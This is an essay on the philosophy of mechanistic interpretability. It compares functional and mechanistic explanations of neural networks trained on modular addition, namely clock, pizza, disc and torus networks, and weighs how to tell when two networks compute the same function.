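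Rumana concedes the point for questions of the form "why this rather than that?", such as why the times were equal rather than unequal. But a full explanation of one person's response on one occasion would have to include everything that made a difference to it, including parts of the brain. Rumana therefore limits Piccinini and Craver's conclusion to full explanations of single events. This restriction makes the argument easier to defend but much less useful for networks. Researchers usually want to know why one type of network fails on sums that another type gets right, which is a contrastive question about a whole class of networks. They seldom want a complete account of one output.

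Rumana also offers the critics a different argument. Sternberg's instructions, not the participants' brains, determined which answers were correct. Similarly, 2 is the right answer to 30 + 31 on a clock with 59 hours, whatever is inside the network. If a functional analysis explains how a system gets answers *right*, it refers to something outside the mechanism. Rumana leaves open whether this view of tasks is correct, since many philosophers would define a task by what a mechanism does or evolved to do.

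Rumana counts Barrett, Weiskopf and Shapiro among those who think that leaving out the objects is enough to make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation. Defenders of this view can point out that behaviour alone often favours one analysis over another. Cummins compared two multiplying machines. One adds a number to itself repeatedly, so multiplying by 24 takes it twice as long as multiplying by 12. The other works digit by digit, as children learn to do at school, and doesn't slow down in this way, so an observer could tell the machines apart by timing them.

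A digit-by-digit machine could delay its answers to imitate the other machine. The defenders reply that the simpler hypothesis is usually better, and that disabling the delay in an experiment would expose the imitation.

Egan goes further and defends explanations that include no steps at all. In her account, a system computes addition if its physical states can stand for numbers so that the states for two numbers cause the state for their sum. To explain how people keep their eyes still in the dark, for example, neuroscientists have proposed that the brain contains an integrator, which keeps a running total of its inputs. Someone who learns this can apply the mathematics of integration and predict responses that nobody has measured yet. Egan adds that a full explanation must cover why computing this function is useful in the system's normal surroundings.

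Mechanists would call this a description of what needs explaining. I think Egan's view is more convincing for brains, because discovering which function a brain area computes can take decades and makes sense of confusing data. But the researchers who study adders trained them to add, so they knew the function from the start and stating it explains little.

### Testing the argument on an adder

These philosophers took their examples from psychology and neuroscience, but their criteria also apply to a functional analysis of adders. In this analysis, an adder places the hours on a circle, combines the two points, and reads off the answer.

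Researchers can look for the circle described in the first step, and they may not find it. Only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer transformers met their criterion for circular embeddings. A circle is a pattern across the embeddings of all 59 hours rather than a single unit, but it is a part in a reasonably strict sense, because an experimenter can delete it or keep it and delete everything else. The deletions also showed that it was incorrect to describe only one circle, because Zhong and colleagues' main pizza network got most of the sums wrong when only one was left.

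"Combine" is a filler term, like "process" or "regulate" in biology, and doesn't name a part of the mechanism. It covers both the clock algorithm, which multiplies the coordinates, and the pizza algorithm, which averages the points and doubles the angle. Strictly speaking, learning how a network combines the points only adds detail to the sketch, but that detail lets us answer questions that we can't answer from the sketch alone.

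Suppose an experimenter takes the sum 1 + 3 on a seven-hour clock with one circle and moves the point for 1 twice as far from the centre. In an ideal clock network, all the scores double and 4 still has the highest. In an ideal pizza network, the midpoint shifts towards the point for 1, changing its direction from 103° to 80°. Doubling the angle now gives 160° instead of 206°, and the closest hour is 3. The description "combine the two points" is not enough to predict which will happen.

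Looking inside a network can also correct the functional analysis. Yip and colleagues' main network had extra circles with doubled frequency, which made the margins of its correct answers more even. None of the three steps corresponds to these circles. Among trained networks, they are also the closest match to the machine that delays its answers. The network's logits looked more like a clock's, although its units worked like a pizza's, so a researcher who judged by the logits alone would have misidentified how it carried out the "combine" step. Disabling the extra circles, as the defenders of functional analysis recommend, would help to reveal this mismatch, but only someone who has looked inside the network knows which circles to disable.

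This is good evidence for Piccinini and Craver's claim that the gaps matter, but the finished explanation also partly fits Weiskopf's view. In a pizza network, the outgoing weights of the ReLU units complete the doubling of the angle and score the candidates in a single weighted sum, so separate parts do not carry out the analysis's separate steps, "combine" and "read off". The integral that explains the doubling also assumes infinitely many units, which is as much a fiction as JIM's infinitely fast links. A mechanist can answer that this fiction is closely tied to the real parts, since Yip and colleagues measured how far the actual units depart from the integral.

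Whether the original three steps are a satisfactory explanation depends on the question. They explain why deleting every circle would ruin the network's accuracy, but not which sums the network would get wrong first if someone deleted all but one circle.

### The same debate about deep learning

McGrath and Russin's chess example showed that mechanisms can be a guide to functions even when functions are multiply realizable. They find the opposite assumption, which they call methodological autonomy, in Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's well-known 1988 attack on neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks could at best implement the rules and symbols that psychologists already believed in, so psychologists could ignore networks. McGrath and Russin reply that this argument works only if the theory specifies the function completely in advance. Most psychological concepts, such as "executive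 function", are too vague for that, so studying a network that implements one may show that the function works differently than anyone expected. Among adders, "add on a clock with 59 hours" is fully specified, and no discovery about a network's insides could change it, but "combine" is vague, more like "executive function".

McGrath and Russin find the same mistake in Bechtel and Mundale, who argued in the opposite direction. Because studying the brain has taught psychologists so much, Bechtel and Mundale concluded that mental states can't be multiply realized. But we can learn about a function from one mechanism even if other mechanisms also perform it. Likewise, the fact that looking inside adders is useful is not evidence that they all work alike.

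Philosophical accounts of mechanistic interpretability mostly support the mechanists. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi define the field by four requirements. Its explanations must concern the network itself rather than the larger software system around it, refer to real things in the network, trace causes step by step without gaps, and be falsifiable. "Embed, combine, read off" fails the third requirement because it leaves gaps between the causal steps.

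They also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it correctly predicts the network's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if it also correctly predicts the intermediate values at each layer. Someone who explained a pizza network as a clock would predict every answer correctly but get the intermediate values wrong.

Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence) describes how researchers fill in the gaps in a functional explanation. They break a network's behaviour into simpler operations, find the parts that carry them out, and then try to rebuild the mechanism from what they have learned. At OpenAI, Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this with the neurons that detect curves in an image classifier. They worked out how earlier neurons feed into the curve detectors, then set the weights of a blank network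 by hand to match. The artificial detectors responded much like the trained ones. Rebuilding is a demanding test of an explanation because a vague word such as "combine" doesn't specify which weights to set.

Rabiza calls functional analyses of networks mechanism sketches because they leave out the physical hardware. On that view, even an account of every weight and unit would be a sketch unless it also described the chip. This seems too strict for most purposes, since the same weights produce practically the same outputs on different chips.

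Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that the field seeks mechanistic explanations but warn against treating behaviour as irrelevant to them. Errors in unusual cases and patterns of breakdown can suggest a mechanism sketch before anyone examines the network's internals. They also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that there is a single ideal explanation of a network's behaviour, although they accept that how much of its detail is worth having depends on its intended use.

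Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, as a firing neuron contains opening and closing channels, and that no level is more real than the others. In an adder, the circles are the right parts for explaining why it fails on nearly opposite hours, but explaining how it doubles an angle requires describing the individual units.

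## When two networks compute the same function

Fodor, Kim, the sceptics and the mechanists all assume that we can tell when two systems have the same function. Whether two networks have the same function depends on which inputs we compare, what we count as the output and how large a difference we tolerate. Ideal clock and pizza networks compute the same function under some of these choices and different functions under others.

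### Domains, tolerances and outputs

Two networks f and g are functionally equivalent on a set of inputs D, called the domain, if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. Adding inputs to D can make equivalent networks inequivalent, but never the reverse. For example, the functions x and min(1, 2x) are equal at 0 and 1, but at 0.5 they are 0.5 and 1. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, use this pair to show that more networks count as equivalent on a finite grid of inputs than on the whole region around it. The strictest choice of D is all possible inputs, which for a ReLU network means every list of real numbers of the right length.

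Trained networks seldom have exactly equal outputs, so engineers usually allow a tolerance. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) calls two networks ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs always differ by less than ε. ε-equivalence doesn't divide networks into separate groups, because if f is within ε of g, and g is within ε of h, then f and h may still differ by almost 2ε.

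A looser standard requires only that the two networks' outputs differ little on average, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. This average can hide rare disagreements. For example, two networks that give different answers to one of the 3,481 sums on a clock with 59 hours still agree 99.97% of the time if all sums are equally common.

A network's output can be the predicted answer, the probabilities or the logits. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, calls the predicted answer a hard prediction and the scores or probabilities soft predictions. To turn logits into probabilities, a network usually raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Adding 5 to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, while doubling every logit changes the probabilities but not the predicted answer.

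### Clocks and pizzas compared

Suppose an ideal clock and an ideal pizza use the same single circle with 59 points. For each pair of inputs, the pizza's logits are the clock's multiplied by |r|, the distance from the circle's centre to the midpoint of the two inputs. Because 59 is odd, |r| is always positive, so multiplying by it doesn't change the order of the logits. The two networks therefore predict the same answer for all 3,481 pairs.

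Their logits are also identical when the two hours are equal, since |r| is then 1. But for nearly opposite hours, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 and the pizza gives it 0.027. Over all pairs, the average gap between these two scores is 0.363.

| What is compared | On which inputs | Same function? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted answers | All 3,481 pairs | Yes |
| Exact logits | The 59 pairs of equal hours | Yes |
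| Logits, with a tolerance of 1 | All 3,481 pairs | Yes |
| Logits, with a tolerance of 0.5 | All 3,481 pairs | No |
| Predicted answers | Any two points in the plane of the circle | No |

The two networks can also give the same answer considerably different probabilities. For the sum 1 + 5 on the seven-hour clock, with all logits multiplied by ten, the clock network gives the answer 6 a probability of 96%, and the pizza network gives it 49%. Someone who accepts only answers with a probability of at least 90% would get an answer from the clock network but not from the pizza network.

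### Inputs that are not hours

Like the last row of the table, Zhong and colleagues' gradient test concerns inputs that never occur in a sum. It measures how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings, but only 59 separate points represent hours, and a point slightly away from one of them doesn't represent any hour. Two networks with the same outputs throughout a small region around each embedding would have the same gradients there. So when Zhong and colleagues found gradients that a clock couldn't have, they found a difference in function on a larger domain as well as a difference in mechanism.

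Even if the embeddings count as part of the mechanism, an experimenter could distinguish an ideal pizza from an ideal clock by changing only the input. The network looks up an embedding by multiplying the table of embeddings by a list of 59 numbers, with a 1 in the place of the chosen hour and zeros elsewhere. An experimenter could enter a 2 instead of the 1 without changing anything inside the network. This moves the hour's point twice as far from the centre, which can change an ideal pizza's answer but not an ideal clock's.

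This suggests a general argument against multiple realization:

1. Two networks agree on some domain but work differently inside.
2. Different mechanisms respond differently to inputs outside that domain.
3. On a wide enough domain, the networks therefore compute different functions.
4. So they were never two realizers of one function. They only happened to agree on the inputs that someone had compared.

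Bechtel and Mundale said that when brains differ in mechanism, a closer look at the function will usually reveal a difference there too. The argument extends this claim to networks. If it held in every case, apparent multiple realization would always come from comparing networks on too few inputs.

### Differences that no input reveals

The second premise is false as a general rule. Reordering a network's units or rescaling a ReLU unit changes the weights without changing the output for any input. A sceptic can dismiss these changes as trivial, but Zhang and Bölcskei give an example that is harder to dismiss:

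ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The networks ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) both clip x to the range from 0 to 1. For x = 3, the inner ReLU of the first network returns 0 and the outer one returns 1, while the second network computes 3 − 2 = 1. The first network applies its two ReLUs in sequence, in two hidden layers, while the second applies them in parallel, in one. Their outputs agree for every real number, so testing them on a wider range of numbers cannot reveal a difference.

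The hidden units in both networks are needed only for inputs outside the range from 0 to 1. If x is always between 0 and 1, both networks return x, and a single connection without hidden units would do the same.

Zhang and Bölcskei also worked out which changes of this sort are possible. They translated ReLU networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). They proved that two networks agree throughout a bounded box of inputs exactly when one network's formula can be turned into the other's by applying the logic's axioms finitely many times. The theorem covers real-valued weights and excludes only degenerate networks, such as those with units that never switch on. Some axioms rearrange three or more layers at once, so they go well beyond reordering and rescaling.

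It is less clear how common such cases are. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) studied networks with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer. For every such architecture, they found a range of weight settings at which the function determines the weights, apart from reordering the units and rescaling their weights. But they also constructed a range at which the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no unit is superfluous. Both results still hold after any small enough change to the weights. The proofs don't show how often training leads to either range.

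The argument is stronger for tanh units. Zhang and Bölcskei recount that Vlačić and Bölcskei had already extended Sussmann's uniqueness theorem from one hidden layer to any number, again excluding degenerate networks. When a network has more units than its function requires, the function constrains the weights less. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) covers such tanh networks with one hidden layer. Any two parameter settings that compute the same function are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function never changes, and seven segments are enough if half the units could compute it. But exact redundancy of this kind is a coincidence, and a small change in the weights would usually destroy it.

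These theorems also require exactly equal outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) studies models whose output probabilities are only close. For the models it covers, equal probabilities imply that the internal representations are equal up to a linear transformation, provided the data are diverse enough. When the probabilities are only nearly equal, whether the representations must be similar depends on how one measures the closeness of the probabilities and of the representations. So counting two networks as computing the same function when their outputs are only close weakens the inference that they share a mechanism.

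The argument could be rescued if values that experimenters set inside the network counted as inputs, but it would then be true by definition that systems with different mechanisms compute different functions. A "function" that includes every such intervention describes the mechanism, because the effect of an intervention depends on how the network is built. In the two-layer clipping network, setting the first hidden unit to 0 makes the output 1 for every x. In the one-layer network, setting ReLU(x) to 0 makes the output −2 when x = 3.

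The argument still provides a useful one-way test. Two networks that respond differently to some unusual input can't have the same mechanism, but networks that respond alike to every input may still work differently, as the clipping networks do. The recurrent and feed-forward systems in *Same behavior, different mechanism* are a weaker example of this, since they match for every input at one delay but not at others.

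### How hard it is to check

On the domain of whole hours, anyone can check whether two adders are equivalent by running each 3,481 times. On a continuous domain, the inputs can't all be tested one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) determined how hard it is to decide whether two networks are exactly equal on all real inputs. One can combine the two into a single network that computes their difference, and check whether it outputs zero everywhere.

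A computer can quickly check whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer outputs zero everywhere. Each unit puts a crease in the output along a flat boundary, and these creases must cancel if the output is zero everywhere. If they do cancel, the output is a linear formula, and testing it on one more point than there are input variables shows whether it is always zero, as long as the points are suitably spread out.

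With two or more hidden layers, deciding whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-complete. A single input on which the networks differ quickly proves that they aren't equivalent. But no known method can confirm equivalence efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof that the problem is this hard turns logic puzzles into networks. For example, the puzzle "x₁ is false, and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is true" has one solution, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The corresponding network outputs zero everywhere except in a small area around the point (0, 1). If the puzzle had no solution, the network would output zero everywhere, so checking whether it is equivalent to a network that always outputs zero shows whether the puzzle has a solution.

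This also shows that two networks can agree on random tests without computing the same function. For a puzzle with 20 variables and one solution, the two networks differ on less than one part in 10²⁶ of the cube of inputs between 0 and 1. They are practically identical on average, and random tests would almost certainly miss the difference. Trained networks needn't contain such a region, but agreement on a sample of inputs doesn't rule it out.

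Allowing a tolerance can make checking harder. Exact equality is easy to check with one hidden layer because the creases have to cancel, but checking equality within a tolerance requires finding the output's highest and lowest points. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that even with one hidden layer, it is coNP-hard to check that an output stays below a given bound. Restricting the inputs to a small region doesn't make this easier. Checking can be hard even with a single input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether the output stays within ⅛ of zero is coNP-complete for deep networks with one input between 0 and 1 and layers at most four units wide.

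These results concern the worst case, and engineers can often do better when the two networks are closely related. Teuber and colleagues wanted to verify that a pruned network, made smaller by removing weights, still behaves like the original. If both outputs could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, bounding them separately shows only that they differ by at most 1. VeryDiff, the tool Teuber and colleagues built, instead bounds the difference between the networks layer by layer. For identical copies, this difference is zero at every layer, which immediately proves them equivalent. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose verifier.

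The method depends on corresponding layers having similar weights, so it would probably be of little use for comparing a network that uses the Clock algorithm with one that uses the Pizza algorithm. The method also didn't help verify that two networks always predict the same class, a problem that Teuber and colleagues proved is also coNP-complete. When two classes have almost the same score, even a tiny difference between the networks can change the prediction. The researchers therefore proposed a weaker standard that accounts for the networks' confidence, and VeryDiff could verify this for much larger parts of the input space.

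For the largest models, comparisons are usually between two software implementations of the same model. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) notes that tests against a trusted implementation give empirical evidence of equivalence but do not formally prove it, even when they compare intermediate values.

### Which domain to choose

The choice of domain favours some philosophical views over others. If the function is just the predicted answer to each of the 3,481 sums, clocks and pizzas are two realizers of one function, as both Fodor's and Kim's arguments require. If the function also includes the logits or the response to inputs that aren't hours, clocks and pizzas compute different functions, and sceptics can say that this is not a case of multiple realization.

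But two clocks that use circles with different frequencies also give the wrong candidates different logits. By the sceptics' standard, these clocks compute different functions, even though they use the same algorithm. If the standard is strict enough, almost every trained network has its own function. There is then no multiple realization, but there are also no generalizations about networks that share a function, because hardly any do.

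The right domain depends on the purpose of the comparison. The training examples are suitable for asking what the loss could have determined, but they are too narrow for most other purposes. On its training pairs alone, Nanda and colleagues' network computed nearly the same function before grokking as the finished adder did, though it couldn't yet add pairs outside that set.

For someone deciding whether to replace one network with another, it is better to compare them on the range of inputs they will receive in use. The use also determines which output to compare. If a display shows only the answer, the networks' predictions need to match, but if a system passes uncertain cases to a person, their probabilities need to be similar.

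Comparing two networks on all possible inputs makes sense if an attacker might choose the inputs, but most of these inputs have no right answer. A 2 in the place of an hour isn't an hour, so treating it differently doesn't make either network better at adding.

To test whether findings about one adder hold for another, it is best to define the function narrowly, as giving the right answer to all 3,481 sums. Researchers can then try to predict a new adder's logits, gradients and responses to strange inputs. If the definition also covered the logits, a finding about which sums adders are least confident of would only restate the definition.

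## Whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or one

Clock and pizza networks are the standard example of networks that add correctly by different algorithms. They also looked like a simple counterexample to the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internal solutions. In 2025, researchers based mainly in Montreal argued in two papers that they are not a counterexample. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, describes a general procedure that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all share. In the second paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the networks' internals more directly and concluded that ordinary training doesn't produce the clock.

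### Adding with remainders

The shared procedure is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits one sum into several smaller ones. For example, to add 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour clock, one can use the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4:

1. Divided by 3, the two hours leave remainders of 2 and 0, which add up to 2. The answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11.
2. Divided by 4, they leave remainders of 0 and 2, which also add up to 2. The answer must be 2, 6 or 10.
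3. The only hour on both lists is 2.

Each list is a coset, a set of hours that leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number, here 3 or 4. Exactly one hour always appears on both lists because 3 and 4 have no common factor and multiply to 12.

A single ReLU unit can detect a coset. Suppose a unit receives cos(2πka/p) for hour a on a clock with p hours. On a six-hour clock with frequency k = 2, the input is 1 for hours 0 and 3 and −½ for the other four. The ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so the unit responds only to the coset {0, 3}. A seven-hour clock has no such cosets because 7 is prime. With the same frequency, the unit receives 1 for hour 0, 0.62 for hours 3 and 4, and negative numbers for the rest. McCracken and colleagues call a set like {3, 0, 4} an approximate coset. Its members are neighbours on the circle for k = 2, where the hours run in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2,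 6, 3.

One approximate coset leaves several candidates, but a second frequency can rule out the wrong ones. If the right answer is 0, the candidates with positive scores are 6, 0 and 1 for k = 1, and 3, 0 and 4 for k = 2. Only 0 is in both sets. A network gets a similar result by adding the scores instead of comparing sets. The right answer then scores 2, and the best wrong answers score 0.40.

In a trained network, a unit has to respond to both hours. McCracken and colleagues found that the input to almost every unit in the first ReLU layer is close to

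cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where w = 2πk/p as before, and the phases φ and ψ determine which two hours the unit prefers. Its outgoing weights raise the scores of answers near the sum of those hours. For example, a unit that prefers 2 and 3 favours 5 and its neighbours on the circle.

They tested this formula on both of Zhong and colleagues' kinds of transformer and on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have ordinary layers but no attention. They trained ten networks for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then replaced the units' inputs with fitted waves. Under most settings, all ten networks still got every sum right. In transformers with several layers, the formula fitted the first layer well, but fitting later layers also required terms that depend directly on a + b.

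However, a network can remain accurate when its weights are replaced with waves of the wrong shape, so accuracy is a weak test of the waves' exact shape. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained MLPs without embeddings on a 97-hour clock and found that their incoming weights followed square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. Replacing these weights with ideal square waves gave 99.92% accuracy, while replacing them with smooth cosines, which fitted the weights less well, gave 99.96%.

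The square waves are still compatible with approximate cosets, because each is positive on a run of neighbouring hours. But this is weak evidence, because the definition counts any run of neighbours on a circle, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoid satisfies their theorem about cosets. Their evidence that networks favour exact cosets where these exist is also mixed. On a 66-hour clock, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. But in 100,000 MLPs trained on a 91-hour clock, all frequencies were about equally common, as they were on an 89-hour clock, which has no exact cosets.

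### How many circles a network needs

The theory is more informative about the number of frequencies, and so of circles, that a network needs. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and adds their scores with equal weight. A wrong answer is a serious rival only if it scores nearly as high as the right one on most of the circles. Each extra circle makes this less likely by roughly a constant factor, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to p. The number of circles therefore has to grow only like the logarithm of p. For one choice of margin, McCracken and colleagues' condition is simply

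m > ln p

If it holds, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than 0.156m. This gives five circles for 59 or 113 hours, and nine for 4,999. Nanda and colleagues' network for 113 hours used five.

The proof is partly heuristic, since it relies on an approximation that is accurate only near the peak of each wave. It also assumes that each circle gives candidate c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock's score without the pizza's extra factor |r|, so the theorem doesn't cover the main difference between the two. In experiments, though, the number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs closely followed the predicted logarithmic curve for moduli up to several thousand.

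This is a real generalization about networks that supposedly used different algorithms, and it isn't part of the definition of an adder. But it doesn't hold for all adders. MLPs with one hidden layer and no embeddings learn every available frequency, or 29 on a 59-hour clock. Adding a second hidden layer or trainable embeddings reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Knowing only that a network adds correctly is therefore not enough to predict how many frequencies it uses.

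In the same paper, McCracken and colleagues suggest why the other networks didn't meet Zhong and colleagues' criterion for circular embeddings. Researchers look for circles by plotting two of the embeddings' main components against each other. The plot is a circle if the components have the same frequency and a looping curve if they don't. McCracken and colleagues illustrated this with an MLP on a 91-hour clock. If this explanation is right, many of the apparently non-circular networks also use circles, although one example can't show how many.

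### Discs and tori

Clocks and pizzas could share a general procedure and still differ in how they combine two hours on a single circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disputed this difference too. They grouped the units of the first ReLU layer by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In a group of 100 units, each pair of hours produces 100 inputs, which define a point in 100-dimensional space. The points for all 3,481 pairs form a shape that depends on the phases.

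If each unit's two phases are equal (φ = ψ), its input can be rewritten as

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The two brackets are the same for every unit in the group, so they determine everything the group receives. They are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and the points lie on a flat disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the inputs depend on four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. Each hour then keeps its own circle, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. An ideal clock would produce a circle, because its attention has already added the angles and all pairs with the same sum land on the same point.

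Zhong and colleagues had published two models as typical examples, the pizza Model A and the clock Model B. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one group of units from each. Both groups showed the disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together showed a torus, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four dimensions.

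They also trained many more networks of four designs: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, MLPs that received the sum of the embeddings, and MLPs that received the embeddings side by side. (The main text gives 703 networks in total, but the appendix gives 703 for each design.) For each unit, they recorded the pair of hours that activated it most strongly, then compared the distributions of these pairs across designs. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, the two kinds of transformer differed by only 0.034, while each differed from the side-by-side MLPs by 0.17 or more. All these differences were statistically significant, including the one between the two kinds of transformer.

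From this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their theorem about discs and tori doesn't prove this, because it assumes that units have the simple two-wave form, which rules out the clock. The conclusion depends on measurements of networks trained to add modulo 59. Even among these, the networks with ordinary attention had some first-layer units containing a term that depends on a + b, as a clock's would. The group's own summary, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, is more moderate. It reports pizza-like units in the first layer of both kinds of transformer and clock-like terms in their later layers and logits.

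Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, also provide indirect evidence about the network in which Nanda and colleagues originally found the clock. They moved the point for one hour slightly in every direction and measured how the ReLU layer's contribution to the logits responded. An ideal clock only rotates and scales such movements, so a small circle of them remains a circle. In the trained network, the circle became an ellipse, typically 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide.

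Fuentes and colleagues didn't compare this figure with a pizza's. An ideal pizza doubles the midpoint's angle and leaves its distance from the centre unchanged, so it stretches a small circle into an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. An ideal torus network gives the same ratio. The measurement therefore can't distinguish a disc from a torus, and other mechanisms might also give a ratio near two. But it suggests that the ReLU layer does much of the combining that Nanda and colleagues attributed to attention.

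### What remains of the measured differences

Zhong and colleagues supported their distinction with measurements that the disc does not fully explain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity, which compares a logit's responses to small changes in the two embeddings, and found a difference of 0.775 between the two kinds of transformer. The most different designs were 1.35 apart. They label the 0.775 difference very strong in a table but call the distance small in the text. On distance irrelevance, which tests whether confidence depends on a − b, the difference was only 0.21. The two kinds of transformer overlap on both measures, so neither can reliably classify a single network.

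Two networks can both have discs and still differ in their gradients, because the disc covers only actual inputs, while gradients also depend on what happens when an embedding moves slightly away from its learned position. Such a move may change the attention weights in a network with ordinary attention, but not in one with constant attention.

Yip and colleagues' main network had discs but also had logits like a clock's, so Model B's even confidence doesn't show that it multiplies. Zhong and colleagues also found that with only one circle left, Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. This is harder to reconcile with a plain disc, because a plain pizza's accuracy would depend on a − b. The units with clock-like terms may explain the difference, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues didn't test this. In their appendix, they conclude that both kinds of transformer are far from simply adding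 the two embeddings. Model B therefore seems to be neither an ideal clock nor a plain pizza.

The claim that both kinds of network run "the same algorithm" also depends on what counts as an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues use the word for what a network does with one circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the whole network's strategy. McCracken and colleagues call earlier findings "different realizations of one algorithmic template", and compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. This treats the difference between clock and pizza as one of implementation, but doesn't refute the two-algorithm reading.

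Two algorithms can always be described as one if the description is abstract enough. Two people who sort playing cards by different methods may both build a sorted hand one card at a time, but that shared template doesn't determine which cards they hold halfway through. The template for adders is useful for predicting the number of circles, but not which sums are hardest for a network.

Papers from 2026 use both descriptions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still describes Nanda and colleagues' network as a clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, which extends the analysis to modular multiplication, cites clocks and pizzas as evidence that one task can have several algorithms. It also cites the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as unifying the two.

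### Adding on a torus

The disc makes the two kinds of transformer look more alike, but the torus is a new source of diversity. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU layer with independent phases adds correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of units grows, provided the phase of each unit's outgoing weights is the sum of its two incoming phases. Swaroop found almost exactly this relation in trained MLPs.

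A torus network also avoids the pizza's weakness. Its units cover all combinations of preferred hours evenly, including combinations of opposite hours. Changing a and b changes which units are active, but the overall pattern of activity stays the same relative to the right answer. In an ideal layer with very many units, the average contribution to the score of candidate c is

(4/3π²) cos(w(a + b − c)) ≈ 0.135 cos(w(a + b − c))

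This is the clock's score multiplied by a constant. A torus network therefore gives the same answers as the clock, with the same even confidence, but without multiplication in an attention layer. Zhong and colleagues' measures can't distinguish the two either, because the side-by-side MLPs had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as signs of a clock.

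Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see the torus as further evidence for universality, because the disc is a projection of it. Adding the coordinates of the torus's two circles turns its four numbers into the disc's two. They suggest that all these networks approximate one map from a torus to a circle. The formula for this map is the pair of angle-addition identities that define the clock. On this view, the clock describes what the networks compute, and discs and tori are different ways of computing it.

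Projecting the torus onto a disc can lose information that matters for the task. Pairs of exactly opposite hours are separate on the torus, but they all fall at the centre of the disc, so the network needs other circles to tell them apart. The two shapes do belong to one family, but grouping them hides this difference, which affects which sums are hard.

### The same dispute over permutations

Researchers have had a similar disagreement about networks that learn to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. Like modular addition, this is a group operation. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks learn all group operations in the same way. A network would represent each element of the group as a matrix, then multiply the matrices, much as the clock adds angles by multiplying coordinates.

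Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the matrix account, but they have a stake in the dispute, since they also conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group.

Both accounts can be true of a single unit, which can read part of a matrix and thereby detect a coset. The six permutations of three objects correspond to the six ways of rotating or flipping an equilateral triangle onto itself. Each can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix whose bottom-right entry gives the new height of the corner that started at the top. This height is 1 for the two movements that leave the corner at the top and −½ for the other four. The ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so a unit that receives this entry detects a coset, just as the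 unit on the six-hour clock did.

The accounts differ on what the network does next, in particular whether it multiplies the matrices. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to unify them in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. The triangle shows why this is a reasonable aim, but one shared unit doesn't establish that whole networks work alike.

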